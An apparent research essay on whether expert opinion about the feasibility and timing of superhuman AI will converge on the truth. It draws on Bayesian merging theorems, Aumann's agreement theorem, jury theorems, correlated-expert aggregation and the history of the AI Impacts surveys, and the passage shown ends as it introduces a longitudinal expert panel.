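# Will Expert Opinion on Superhuman AI Converge on the Truth?

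## The assumption that experts will get it right

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several large AI companies are trying, and forecasters regularly publish dates and probabilities for its arrival. Many of these forecasters rely on expert opinion. They assume, usually without arguing for it, that AI scientists, computer scientists and government technology advisers will come to hold the right view of whether anyone can build superhuman AI, and roughly when.

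The specialists currently disagree, so a forecaster who is not an AI scientist has to decide whether to wait for them to agree, and whether to believe them if they ever do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the general version of this problem the "novice/2-expert problem". A layperson hears two specialists contradict each other, has no opinion in the field worth relying on, and cannot become a specialist before having to choose. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and ratings from third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

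Track records are the scarcest of these. The RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for AI at roughly human level in all areas). Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it.

Goldman also ties expertise to truth, defining an expert in the strong sense as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. On that definition, "the experts will get it right" is almost true by definition, because someone who is largely wrong about the main questions does not qualify. The assumption is substantive only if "experts" means the people a survey can sample or a minister can hire. Goldman calls them reputational experts, meaning people whom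 others widely believe to be experts.

### What counts as superhuman

Definitions of advanced AI differ mainly in which humans the AI must match or exceed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with one well-educated person and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such people. The RAND review describes a higher standard, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is close to superhuman AI as defined above.

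Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use a much stricter definition. Their artificial superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They also exclude systems superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the vaguer phrase "exceeds human performance" leaves "human" unspecified, so a claimant can pass the test by quietly picking a convenient comparison group.

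In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two sound nearly identical, but the median dates researchers gave for them in 2023 are 69 years apart. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used HLMI for something easier, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

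An American adviser who says that superintelligence is here may only be using the government's new term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI and tells the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition within 60 days. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI".

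### Possibility, sufficiency and timing

The question "Is superhuman AI feasible?" combines three questions. The first is possibility, or whether anyone can build it by any method. An expert might claim that no law of physics prevents a machine from thinking better than any brain. The second is sufficiency, or whether current methods can produce it. Here an expert might claim that today's deep learning systems will become superhuman once they are made larger and improved in ordinary ways. The third is timing, or when it will exist, and an expert might answer that it will more likely than not exist by 2040.

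An expert can doubt that current methods are enough to produce human-level AI and still think that it is possible and may not be far off. According to the RAND review, Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), argues that current-style language models can never reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. But LeCun also said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

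Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, because digital computers have advantages that brains lack. Engineers can run a program faster on better hardware, give it far more working memory, and copy it with everything it has learned. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The researchers are much less sure about timing, and acknowledge that progress with current methods may run into limits by the end of the decade.

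Sarma and colleagues describe the dispute over sufficiency as arguably the central one in AGI forecasting. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Clearing up definitions would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

Keeping the questions separate matters because agreement on one can hide disagreement on another. Take superhuman AI as possible. An expert's probability that it exists by 2040 is then

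P(by 2040) = P(current methods suffice) × P(by 2040 if they do) + P(they don't suffice) × P(by 2040 if they don't).

Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance that current methods suffice for superhuman AI, a 70% chance that it arrives by 2040 if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. The expert's overall probability of arrival by 2040 is then 42% plus 8%, or 50%. A colleague who gives 25%, 80% and 40% for the same three questions also reaches 50%, from 20% plus 30%. A survey that asked only about the date would show the two agreeing. If both then became convinced that current methods had failed, the first would drop to 20% and the second to 40%.

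### Agreement and truth

A group's opinions converge when they become less spread out, and they are accurate when they are close to what happened. People can measure accuracy only on questions that events have settled. Convergence does little to guarantee accuracy, as an invented example shows.

Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2050. Ten experts who had all predicted 2035 would have agreed with each other but been wrong by 15 years. If another ten had predicted 2030, 2034, 2038, 2042, 2046, 2054, 2058, 2062, 2066 and 2070, their average would have been exactly right, even though their predictions differed by up to 40 years.

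A piece of algebra connects the two ideas:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers.

The equation is 225 = 225 − 0 for the unanimous room and 0 = 176 − 176 for the quarrelling room. The quarrelling experts could converge through learning or through deference, and an outsider would see the same narrowing either way. If they have learned something, their individual errors shrink along with the spread, and the average can stay accurate. If everyone defers to the eminent colleague who said 2034, the spread falls to zero and the average goes from exactly right to 16 years wrong.

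Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If a forecaster gave each of fifty AI milestones a 10% chance and fifteen happened, they badly underestimated the pace of progress. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but superhuman AI can arrive for the first time only once, if at all. Any evidence that experts are well calibrated about it therefore has to come from other, smaller questions.

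How much expert agreement should shift a forecaster's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. One expert's "yes" then has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If five experts reach "yes" independently, their ratios multiply to about 7.6. If four of them just repeat the fifth, the combined ratio stays at 1.5.

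Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Coady replies in *When experts disagree*, accepting that it is often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side but denying that the principle behind Goldman's objection holds in general. Coady has a point, at least where followers have chosen their guru with some care, because their choice is then informative. For AI, the practical question is how much of the experts' agreement comes from examining the evidence independently.

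### Who the experts are

Forecasters usually count three groups as experts, and each knows different things. AI researchers know how current systems learn, where they fail and what the latest experiments showed. That knowledge bears most directly on sufficiency and less on timing, which also depends on money, chips and politics. Knowledge also varies within the group. According to the RAND review, the companies that build AI own the most informative data on how much it is speeding up AI research, so a university researcher may know a good deal less than a company engineer.

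Computer scientists in general know about hardware, algorithms, security and the theoretical limits of computation, so they can say whether a claim about what is possible violates a known limit. Most of them are less involved in training the largest models, which may leave them with less at stake but also less evidence to judge from.

Government technology advisers can question people on every side of the debate, and they sometimes see systems before the public does. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. A month's access to a finished model shows advisers what is about to be released, but gives them little idea of what the same company will be able to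 train two years later.

### The 2013 argument for trust

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser posted an explicit case for trusting the world's elite decision-makers to handle the creation of human-level AI, and whatever came after it, without special efforts by outsiders. Muehlhauser was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Visible signals will probably precede advanced AI. New ideas often need years of tweaking before they work, performance in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly risen smoothly, and researchers at the time will probably understand why a successful system succeeds. Leaders are likely to respond to such signals with safety measures, as they did with asteroids, and they will have a stronger self-interest in acting than they do on climate change. They need not understand the science themselves,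 because they will find the upper end of expert opinion through simple markers such as Nobel prizes, and so the precautions they take will work.

Muehlhauser credited the argument's basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, but added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser himself did not endorse the argument, and called it rough and not deductively valid.

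Much of the argument concerns what leaders will do, such as adopting safety measures. The rest is a claim about belief: the signs will appear, specialists will understand them, leaders will find the right specialists, and informed opinion will arrive in time. Using prizes to identify those specialists looks weak, because a prize shows that someone was right about something earlier, and prize-winners disagree. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both far more alarmed than he is about where current systems are heading.

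Muehlhauser gave three reasons for doubt: elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, the chance that no visible signals will precede AI is above 10%, and the safety measures will probably fall short. Only the second reason concerns what people will know, and its 10% figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how likely Muehlhauser thought a clear warning was. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered the original question with "probably not".

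The same post collected other people's opinions and included a warning that they represented no particular group. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that broadly human-competitive AI was coming, and expected governments and researchers to turn to the problem as this became clear. The cryptographer Wei Dai also expected elites to respond, but in a last-minute scramble that would probably come too late.

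MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), by Jonah Sinick, also briefly tested the argument against several historical cases and found a "small but significant challenge" to the hopeful view in the 2008 financial crisis. Brooksley Born, a former head of the US futures regulator, had warned about excessive leverage, but Lawrence Summers and other senior figures ignored the warnings. Somebody in government had seen the danger, but that knowledge was not passed upward successfully.

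MIRI set climate change aside because its stakes were too unlike AI's, but the case still shows how slowly experts can come to agree. People began to see a potential problem in the early 1970s, and a strong scientific consensus on human-caused warming had formed by 2001. If experts took thirty years to agree about superhuman AI, they could easily reach agreement only after it had arrived. MIRI's findings should be treated as tentative, as MIRI itself presented them, because they rest on a shallow investigation of a few cases.

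For the assumption about experts to hold in full, each of these links has to hold:

1. Evidence that bears on the question appears before superhuman AI does.
2. Experts who see the evidence read it in roughly the same way.
3. Experts who have misread it find out and change their minds.
4. The people whom surveys and governments count as experts include the ones who understand the matter, in sensible proportion.
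5. Advisers pass the resulting view on to governments without bending it.
6. All of this happens early enough for someone to use it.

If each of the six links had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. At 80% each, it would hold about 26% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the links are surely not independent, because one spectacular demonstration could strengthen most of them at once and commercial secrecy could weaken several. A government that relies on its advisers needs all six links, but a forecaster who reads the researchers directly can do without the fifth.

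## When shared evidence brings opinions together

People who expect experts to agree eventually usually reason that the experts all see the same evidence. Statisticians and economists have proved that shared evidence can bring very different opinions closer together. The proofs depend on conditions, though, and AI researchers meet some of them better than others.

### Two experts and ten results

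The proofs assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an enthusiast gives a 90% chance that current methods can produce superhuman AI, and a sceptic gives 10%. Both then read about a series of unrelated experiments and consider each result twice as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. Each result therefore doubles the odds for both of them.

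| Results seen | Enthusiast | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 1 | 95% | 18% | 77 |
| 3 | 99% | 47% | 52 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 78% | 22 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99% | 1 |

Nearly all of the change is in the sceptic's probability, but the enthusiast's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's, as they were at the start. The two agree only because all the results favour the same conclusion, which brings both probabilities close to 100%. If five of the ten results had gone the other way, each with a ratio of 1/2, the enthusiast and the sceptic would have finished at 90% and 10%, where they began. Experts in a field with mixed results can therefore disagree for a long time without anyone being unreasonable.

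The agreement also doesn't prove that they read the results correctly. If the experiments had no real bearing on the question, ten of them would still raise both people's confidence to 99% or more. Shared evidence makes people accurate only if the likelihood ratio they share is roughly right.

### What the classical theorems guarantee

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a person who follows Bayes' rule and gives the truth some probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two such people who watch the same sequence of evidence will therefore ultimately agree, however different their starting points.

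David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, works through the proof. If two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their forecasts of everything still to come will converge, and both can be sure of this in advance. The theorem uses a strict measure of closeness, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two people give to any one event. It runs from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1.

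The lecture illustrates merging with a sceptic and an optimist who watch a biased coin. At first the sceptic gives heads an 11% chance and the optimist gives it 89%. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart after 600 flips. The total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99, and halving it would take roughly four times as many flips. AI researchers don't get thousands of clean, repeatable observations on whether their methods will scale to superhuman AI, so a guarantee about the long run may not help them much.

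The condition about zero probabilities is strict but probably not the main obstacle. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so an expert who gives superhuman AI no chance will never change that estimate. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain of 70%, no number of flips will change either person's mind. But an expert who says "never" in conversation may well mean something like 1%, and seven results with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise 1% to more than 50%.

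A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns forecasts of future data. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz point out that people can agree on those forecasts and still disagree about the underlying fact. In one of their examples, experts with access to the same data disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The important question was whether the weapons existed, rather than how often reports of them would appear. Two AI researchers could likewise agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether systems with those scores are on the way to superhuman AI.

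### When people read the evidence differently

Suppose the results that the enthusiast and the sceptic see are records on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. The sceptic now thinks a new record is equally likely whether or not current methods suffice, perhaps because companies tune their systems to the test. The sceptic's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and their probability stays at 10% however many records are set. The enthusiast still doubles the odds with each record, so the same evidence widens the gap between them from 80 percentage points to almost 90. Researchers do disagree about benchmarks in this way, and the arithmetic is the same whoever is right.

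Few people dismiss a whole line of evidence outright. A modest suspicion can do lasting damage too. Suppose both experts are 90% confident that the benchmark is sound, in which case each record has a ratio of 2. They keep a 10% suspicion that it is empty, and they think an empty benchmark would produce records just as often as a sound one would if current methods sufficed. The combined likelihood ratio of ten records is then

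1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9,

instead of 1,024. Further records can never push it past 10, because an empty benchmark would also produce a long run of them. The sceptic can't get above about 53%, while the enthusiast approaches 99%. That leaves 46 points between two people who have seen everything, interpret it by the same rules and made no mistakes.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend this sort of suspicion with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence of a programme, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect that their instruments were faulty.

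If the two experts reduce their suspicion of the benchmark from 10% to 1%, the permanent gap shrinks from 46 points to about 8. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a tiny doubt can leave a substantial gap. In their simplest set-up, two people watch the same public signals, each of type *a* or type *b*, to find out whether A or B is true. In the standard theory, each person is certain how often *a* will turn up in either case. Acemoglu and colleagues instead give every other frequency a little probability, then shrink that doubt towards zero. Each person becomes almost sure of learning the truth. Yet for every version of the standard theory, there is a way to shrink the doubt that leaves both people almost sure they will remain a substantial distance apart.

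Here is their example with invented percentages filled in. One person starts with a 1/3 probability that A is true and the other with 2/3. The first expects signal *a* about 70% of the time if A is true and 30% if B is. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each also has a tiny suspicion that the signals mean nothing. If the frequency of *a* settles at 70%, the first person becomes nearly certain of A. The second, who expected 72%, concludes that the signals mean nothing and stays at 2/3. If it settles at 72%, the second becomes nearly certain of A and the first stays at 1/3. If it settles somewhere neither expected, both stay where they started. In every case they end up at least 1/3 apart.

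The example looks contrived, since hardly anyone would throw out a long record over two percentage points, and its result does depend on the shape of the doubt. In a smoother version, if the doubt falls off quickly, like a normal or exponential curve, agreement returns as the doubt shrinks to nothing. If it falls off slowly, like a Pareto curve or a t-distribution, some disagreement remains even then. Slow fall-off is fairly common, because someone whose doubt follows a normal curve of unknown width ends up with a t-distribution. AI researchers seldom know how noisy their evidence is, so the slow case seems more realistic for them.

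Even then the gap can be small. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and the Pareto curve falls off with the square of the distance. The paper's formula puts them only about 1 point apart in the long run if they expect frequencies of 70% and 75%, but about 26 points apart if they expect 60% and 90%. Large permanent disagreements of this kind arise only when people differ a lot about what the evidence should look like.

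Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small enough, opinions come very close and stay close for a long time before they separate again. This happens because early observations carry only coarse information, which both people interpret in nearly the same way. Researchers with only a few decades of evidence might never reach the point where opinions separate. The problem with the suspect benchmark is more pressing because it appears within ten observations.

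### Why talking may not settle it

Experts also talk to each other, which might close gaps that public evidence leaves open. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Priors are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have quite different information.

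Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by considering every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts the chance of heads at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange takes longer if each may have made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made. A stated 2/3 could then come from a single head, or from three heads and a tail. The theorem implies that the two will still reach the same number if they keep exchanging revised ones. An AI researcher's "70% by 2040" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could rest on years of experiments or on one impressive demonstration, but researchers rarely go through round after round of revision with each other.

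Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an example in which one person assigns an event a probability of 1/2, another assigns it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still disagree because the second person isn't sure that the first knows the second's number.

Neither assumption fits AI experts well. A researcher who came to AI through neural networks and one who came through formal logic plausibly started with different ideas of what intelligence requires, and shared evidence doesn't reliably erase such differences. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people can differ only because they have different information, which amounts to assuming common priors. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he thought the evidence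 was inconclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic bias.

Common knowledge is even less realistic. It can arise when people tell each other their probabilities and trust what they hear. Most AI researchers have never compared probabilities with most of their peers, and company staff often can't disclose the unpublished results behind their opinions. Listeners may also discount what a colleague who owns shares in an AI company tells them. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that it is common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates on it by the standard rule.

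The theorem is more useful for diagnosing lasting disagreement. If experts still disagree strongly after years of open argument, at least one of its assumptions must be false for them. They may have started from different priors, distrust each other's reports, or suspect each other of bias. An outsider can't tell from this which side is right.

### Lopsided evidence on possibility

If someone builds superhuman AI, that settles whether it can be built. Success could not happen if superhuman AI were impossible, so its likelihood ratio is infinite, and anyone with a prior above zero would become certain. Experts would still have to agree that the system was superhuman, which could take a while because so many definitions are in use. Failure is much weaker evidence, because we would also expect years without success if superhuman AI were possible but hard to build.

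Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that superhuman AI is achievable, and thinks that if it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. Twenty years then pass without it. The chance of that was 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if superhuman AI is achievable, and 100% if it isn't. The expert's new probability that it is achievable is

(0.8 × 0.36) / (0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2) ≈ 0.59.

Two decades of failure have taken 21 points off the expert's belief. It would take about 70 years to bring it down to 10%.

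How fast belief falls depends on how soon the expert expected success. With a 20% chance of success a year, belief would fall to about 4% after the same twenty years, but with a 1% chance it would still be 77%. So when nothing happens, experts who expected success soon have to change their minds much more than those who expected a long wait.

Real experts are also unsure of the yearly chance of success, which slows the process further. Suppose an expert splits the original 80% equally between "achievable, at 5% a year" and "achievable, at 1% a year". After twenty years without success, the expert's total belief that superhuman AI is achievable falls only to 70%. Belief in the 5% version drops from 40% to 21%, while belief in the 1% version rises from 40% to 49%. In this example, the wait changes the expert's view of when superhuman AI might arrive more than their view of whether it is possible.

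If superhuman AI is possible, the only observation sure to make experts agree is a working example, which would come too late for anyone who wanted a forecast. If it is impossible, they could disagree for most of a century. A proof that some law of physics or computation rules it out would end the argument sooner, but nobody has one that specialists generally accept. Partial successes can also shift expert opinion in the meantime, provided experts agree on what those successes mean.

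The claim that current methods are enough should be somewhat easier to test. Its supporters often expect results fairly soon, so a decade of stalled progress would be strong evidence against it. That evidence would be weaker if a shortage of chips or money could explain the delay.

### Why a large majority can still be wrong

A forecaster who can't wait for the experts to agree might go with the majority instead. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic justification in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, and that each independently has the same probability, above 1/2, of being right. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, however,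 a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make voters' judgments independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. When these mislead one voter, they tend to mislead others as well. Shared evidence therefore helps experts agree, but it also makes their agreement less informative to a forecaster.

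Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence available to the field points the right way, in which case each expert is right 70% of the time, and a 20% chance that it misleads, in which case each is right only 30% of the time. In either case, the experts judge independently of one another. Even a very large crowd is then right only about 80% of the time, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong whenever the evidence misleads. The correlation between any two experts' being right is only about 0.11. If it were zero, Condorcet's theorem would make a very large crowd almost infallible, since each expert is right 62% of the time overall.

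The encyclopedia entry treats this as a general dilemma. To make votes independent, a theorist has to hold fixed everything the voters have in common, and in some of the resulting situations the voters will do worse than chance. The entry therefore rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible in favor of the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

Even the weaker claim has exceptions. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, proves that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, adding jurors can make the jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more helps. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still gives the right answer in the limit if the average covariance between voters (roughly, how far they err together) becomes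 small as the group grows. In AI research, that would require newcomers to bring different evidence or ways of thinking, because newcomers who read the same papers and run the same benchmarks would leave the average covariance about the same.

### How many independent opinions?

For numerical estimates, such as arrival dates, we can measure the information lost to dependence by asking how many independent sources would be worth as much as the dependent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that this number is smaller than the number of dependent sources, often much smaller.

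Suppose that *n* experts make errors with the same variance, σ², averaging zero over many questions, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For *m* independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts, a formula that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, also use:

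*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If a survey reaches 1,580 researchers and *r* is 0.1, the formula gives 1,580/158.9, or about ten. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so surveying ten times as many researchers would still give about ten.

The assumed correlation of 0.1 is low compared with other fields. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied more than fifty years of forecasts from a US survey of professional forecasters. The forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 for economic growth and about 0.6 for inflation. For the shortest-range growth forecasts, averaging five forecasts instead of using one cut the mean squared error by about 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by only about 18%.

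Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels that had answered some questions with known answers. They could reject independence in only about half of the cases, which they thought might be weaker evidence of dependence than many would expect. But their test may have missed some dependence, because it tended to detect less on panels with few checkable answers. They looked more closely at two panels, recording whether each expert's estimates fell above or below the truth. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear-safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents.

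| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 1,580 experts | Where a similar value was found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 | |
| 0.01 | 94 | |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | |
| 0.32 | 3.1 | Office rents (Kallen and Cooke) |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | Nuclear safety (Kallen and Cooke) |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | Inflation (Diebold and colleagues) |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | Economic growth (Diebold and colleagues) |

Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of that correlation may come from good judges tracking the same truth, even if they share no mistakes.

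Nobody can calculate *r* for forecasts of superhuman AI, because calculating errors requires an outcome, but Broomell and Budescu's model suggests where it might be high. In the model, experts form opinions by weighing several cues, and the correlation between the cues is central to how closely the experts agree. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue, their opinions will be as correlated as the cues are, apart from random noise. If scores on different AI benchmarks rise and fall together, a forecaster gains little by consulting people who follow different benchmarks.

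With *r* at 0.1, adding another thousand researchers like the first 1,580 would raise the effective number by about 0.02. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1, if the forecaster gave that expert enough weight.

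## How AI researchers' views have moved since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect. It has surveyed them four times with almost identical questions. In 2016, researchers saw an even chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) would arrive by 2061. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date was 2042.

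Researchers' expectations have clearly changed, but it is much less clear whether they agree with each other more, or how much of the change comes from differences in who answered the surveys.

### Four rounds of one survey

Grace explains in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no special reason to reply. The team also sent many reminders and offered $50 for taking part.

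| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns whole occupations instead of tasks. All the dates assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest survey round, and the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports its dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers 21 months before publishing them, so researchers gave the 2042 date before the events of 2025 and 2026.

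The survey's response rate has halved since 2016. In 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, then removed those it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and Grace found some signs of that in 2023. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

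*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reported a 50% date for HLMI that was 30 years away for Asian respondents and 74 years away for North Americans. A change in the regional mix could therefore move the overall date by several years without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts tripled the number of venues in 2023, and the HLMI date fell furthest in that round. The wider sample may explain part of the fall, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third rounds, seems more likely to be the main cause.

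The dates in the table also depend on how AI Impacts processes the answers. Some respondents see three probabilities and give a year for each, while others see three years and give a probability for each. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. These calls can change the dates. For FAOL in 2016, the averaged curve reached 50% after about 120 years, but the median respondent's own 50% date was 100 years away.

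### Two wordings, 56 years apart

In 2024, researchers predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two dates should be nearly the same, with FAOL first if anything. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts defines FAOL by what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them. Deployment can therefore explain the gap only if respondents misread the question. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the phrasing both contribute.

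AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one version of the questions, so the two groups should hold the same views on average. The gap between their answers therefore comes mainly from the difference in the questions. Quoting 2042 as the field's opinion requires a reason for choosing it over 2098.

The gap also makes it hard to say how far opinion has shifted. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved by about 18 years and the FAOL date by 66. The latest change in the HLMI date, from 2047 to 2042, is far smaller than the difference made by rewording the question.

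Comparing rounds would still make sense if the wording distorted every round in the same way. In proportion, it nearly did. FAOL was about four times as far off as HLMI in each round, at 142 years against 38 in 2022, 93 against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024. The gap in years was less stable, shrinking from about 104 to 69 and then 56. On either wording, the expected wait roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, which seems a fairer summary of the change than any number of years.

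From 2016 to 2022, the forecasts under the two wordings moved in opposite directions. The HLMI date moved a year or two earlier, while the FAOL date moved almost thirty years later. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that researchers' expectations changed much over that period.

Question wording affects near-term forecasts less than long-term ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labor by 2037. Those dates are 10 years apart, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates. The surveys are therefore more useful for learning whether experts take early arrival seriously than for getting a central estimate.

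### Asking the same people twice

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. It surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing samples. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute also surveys the public.

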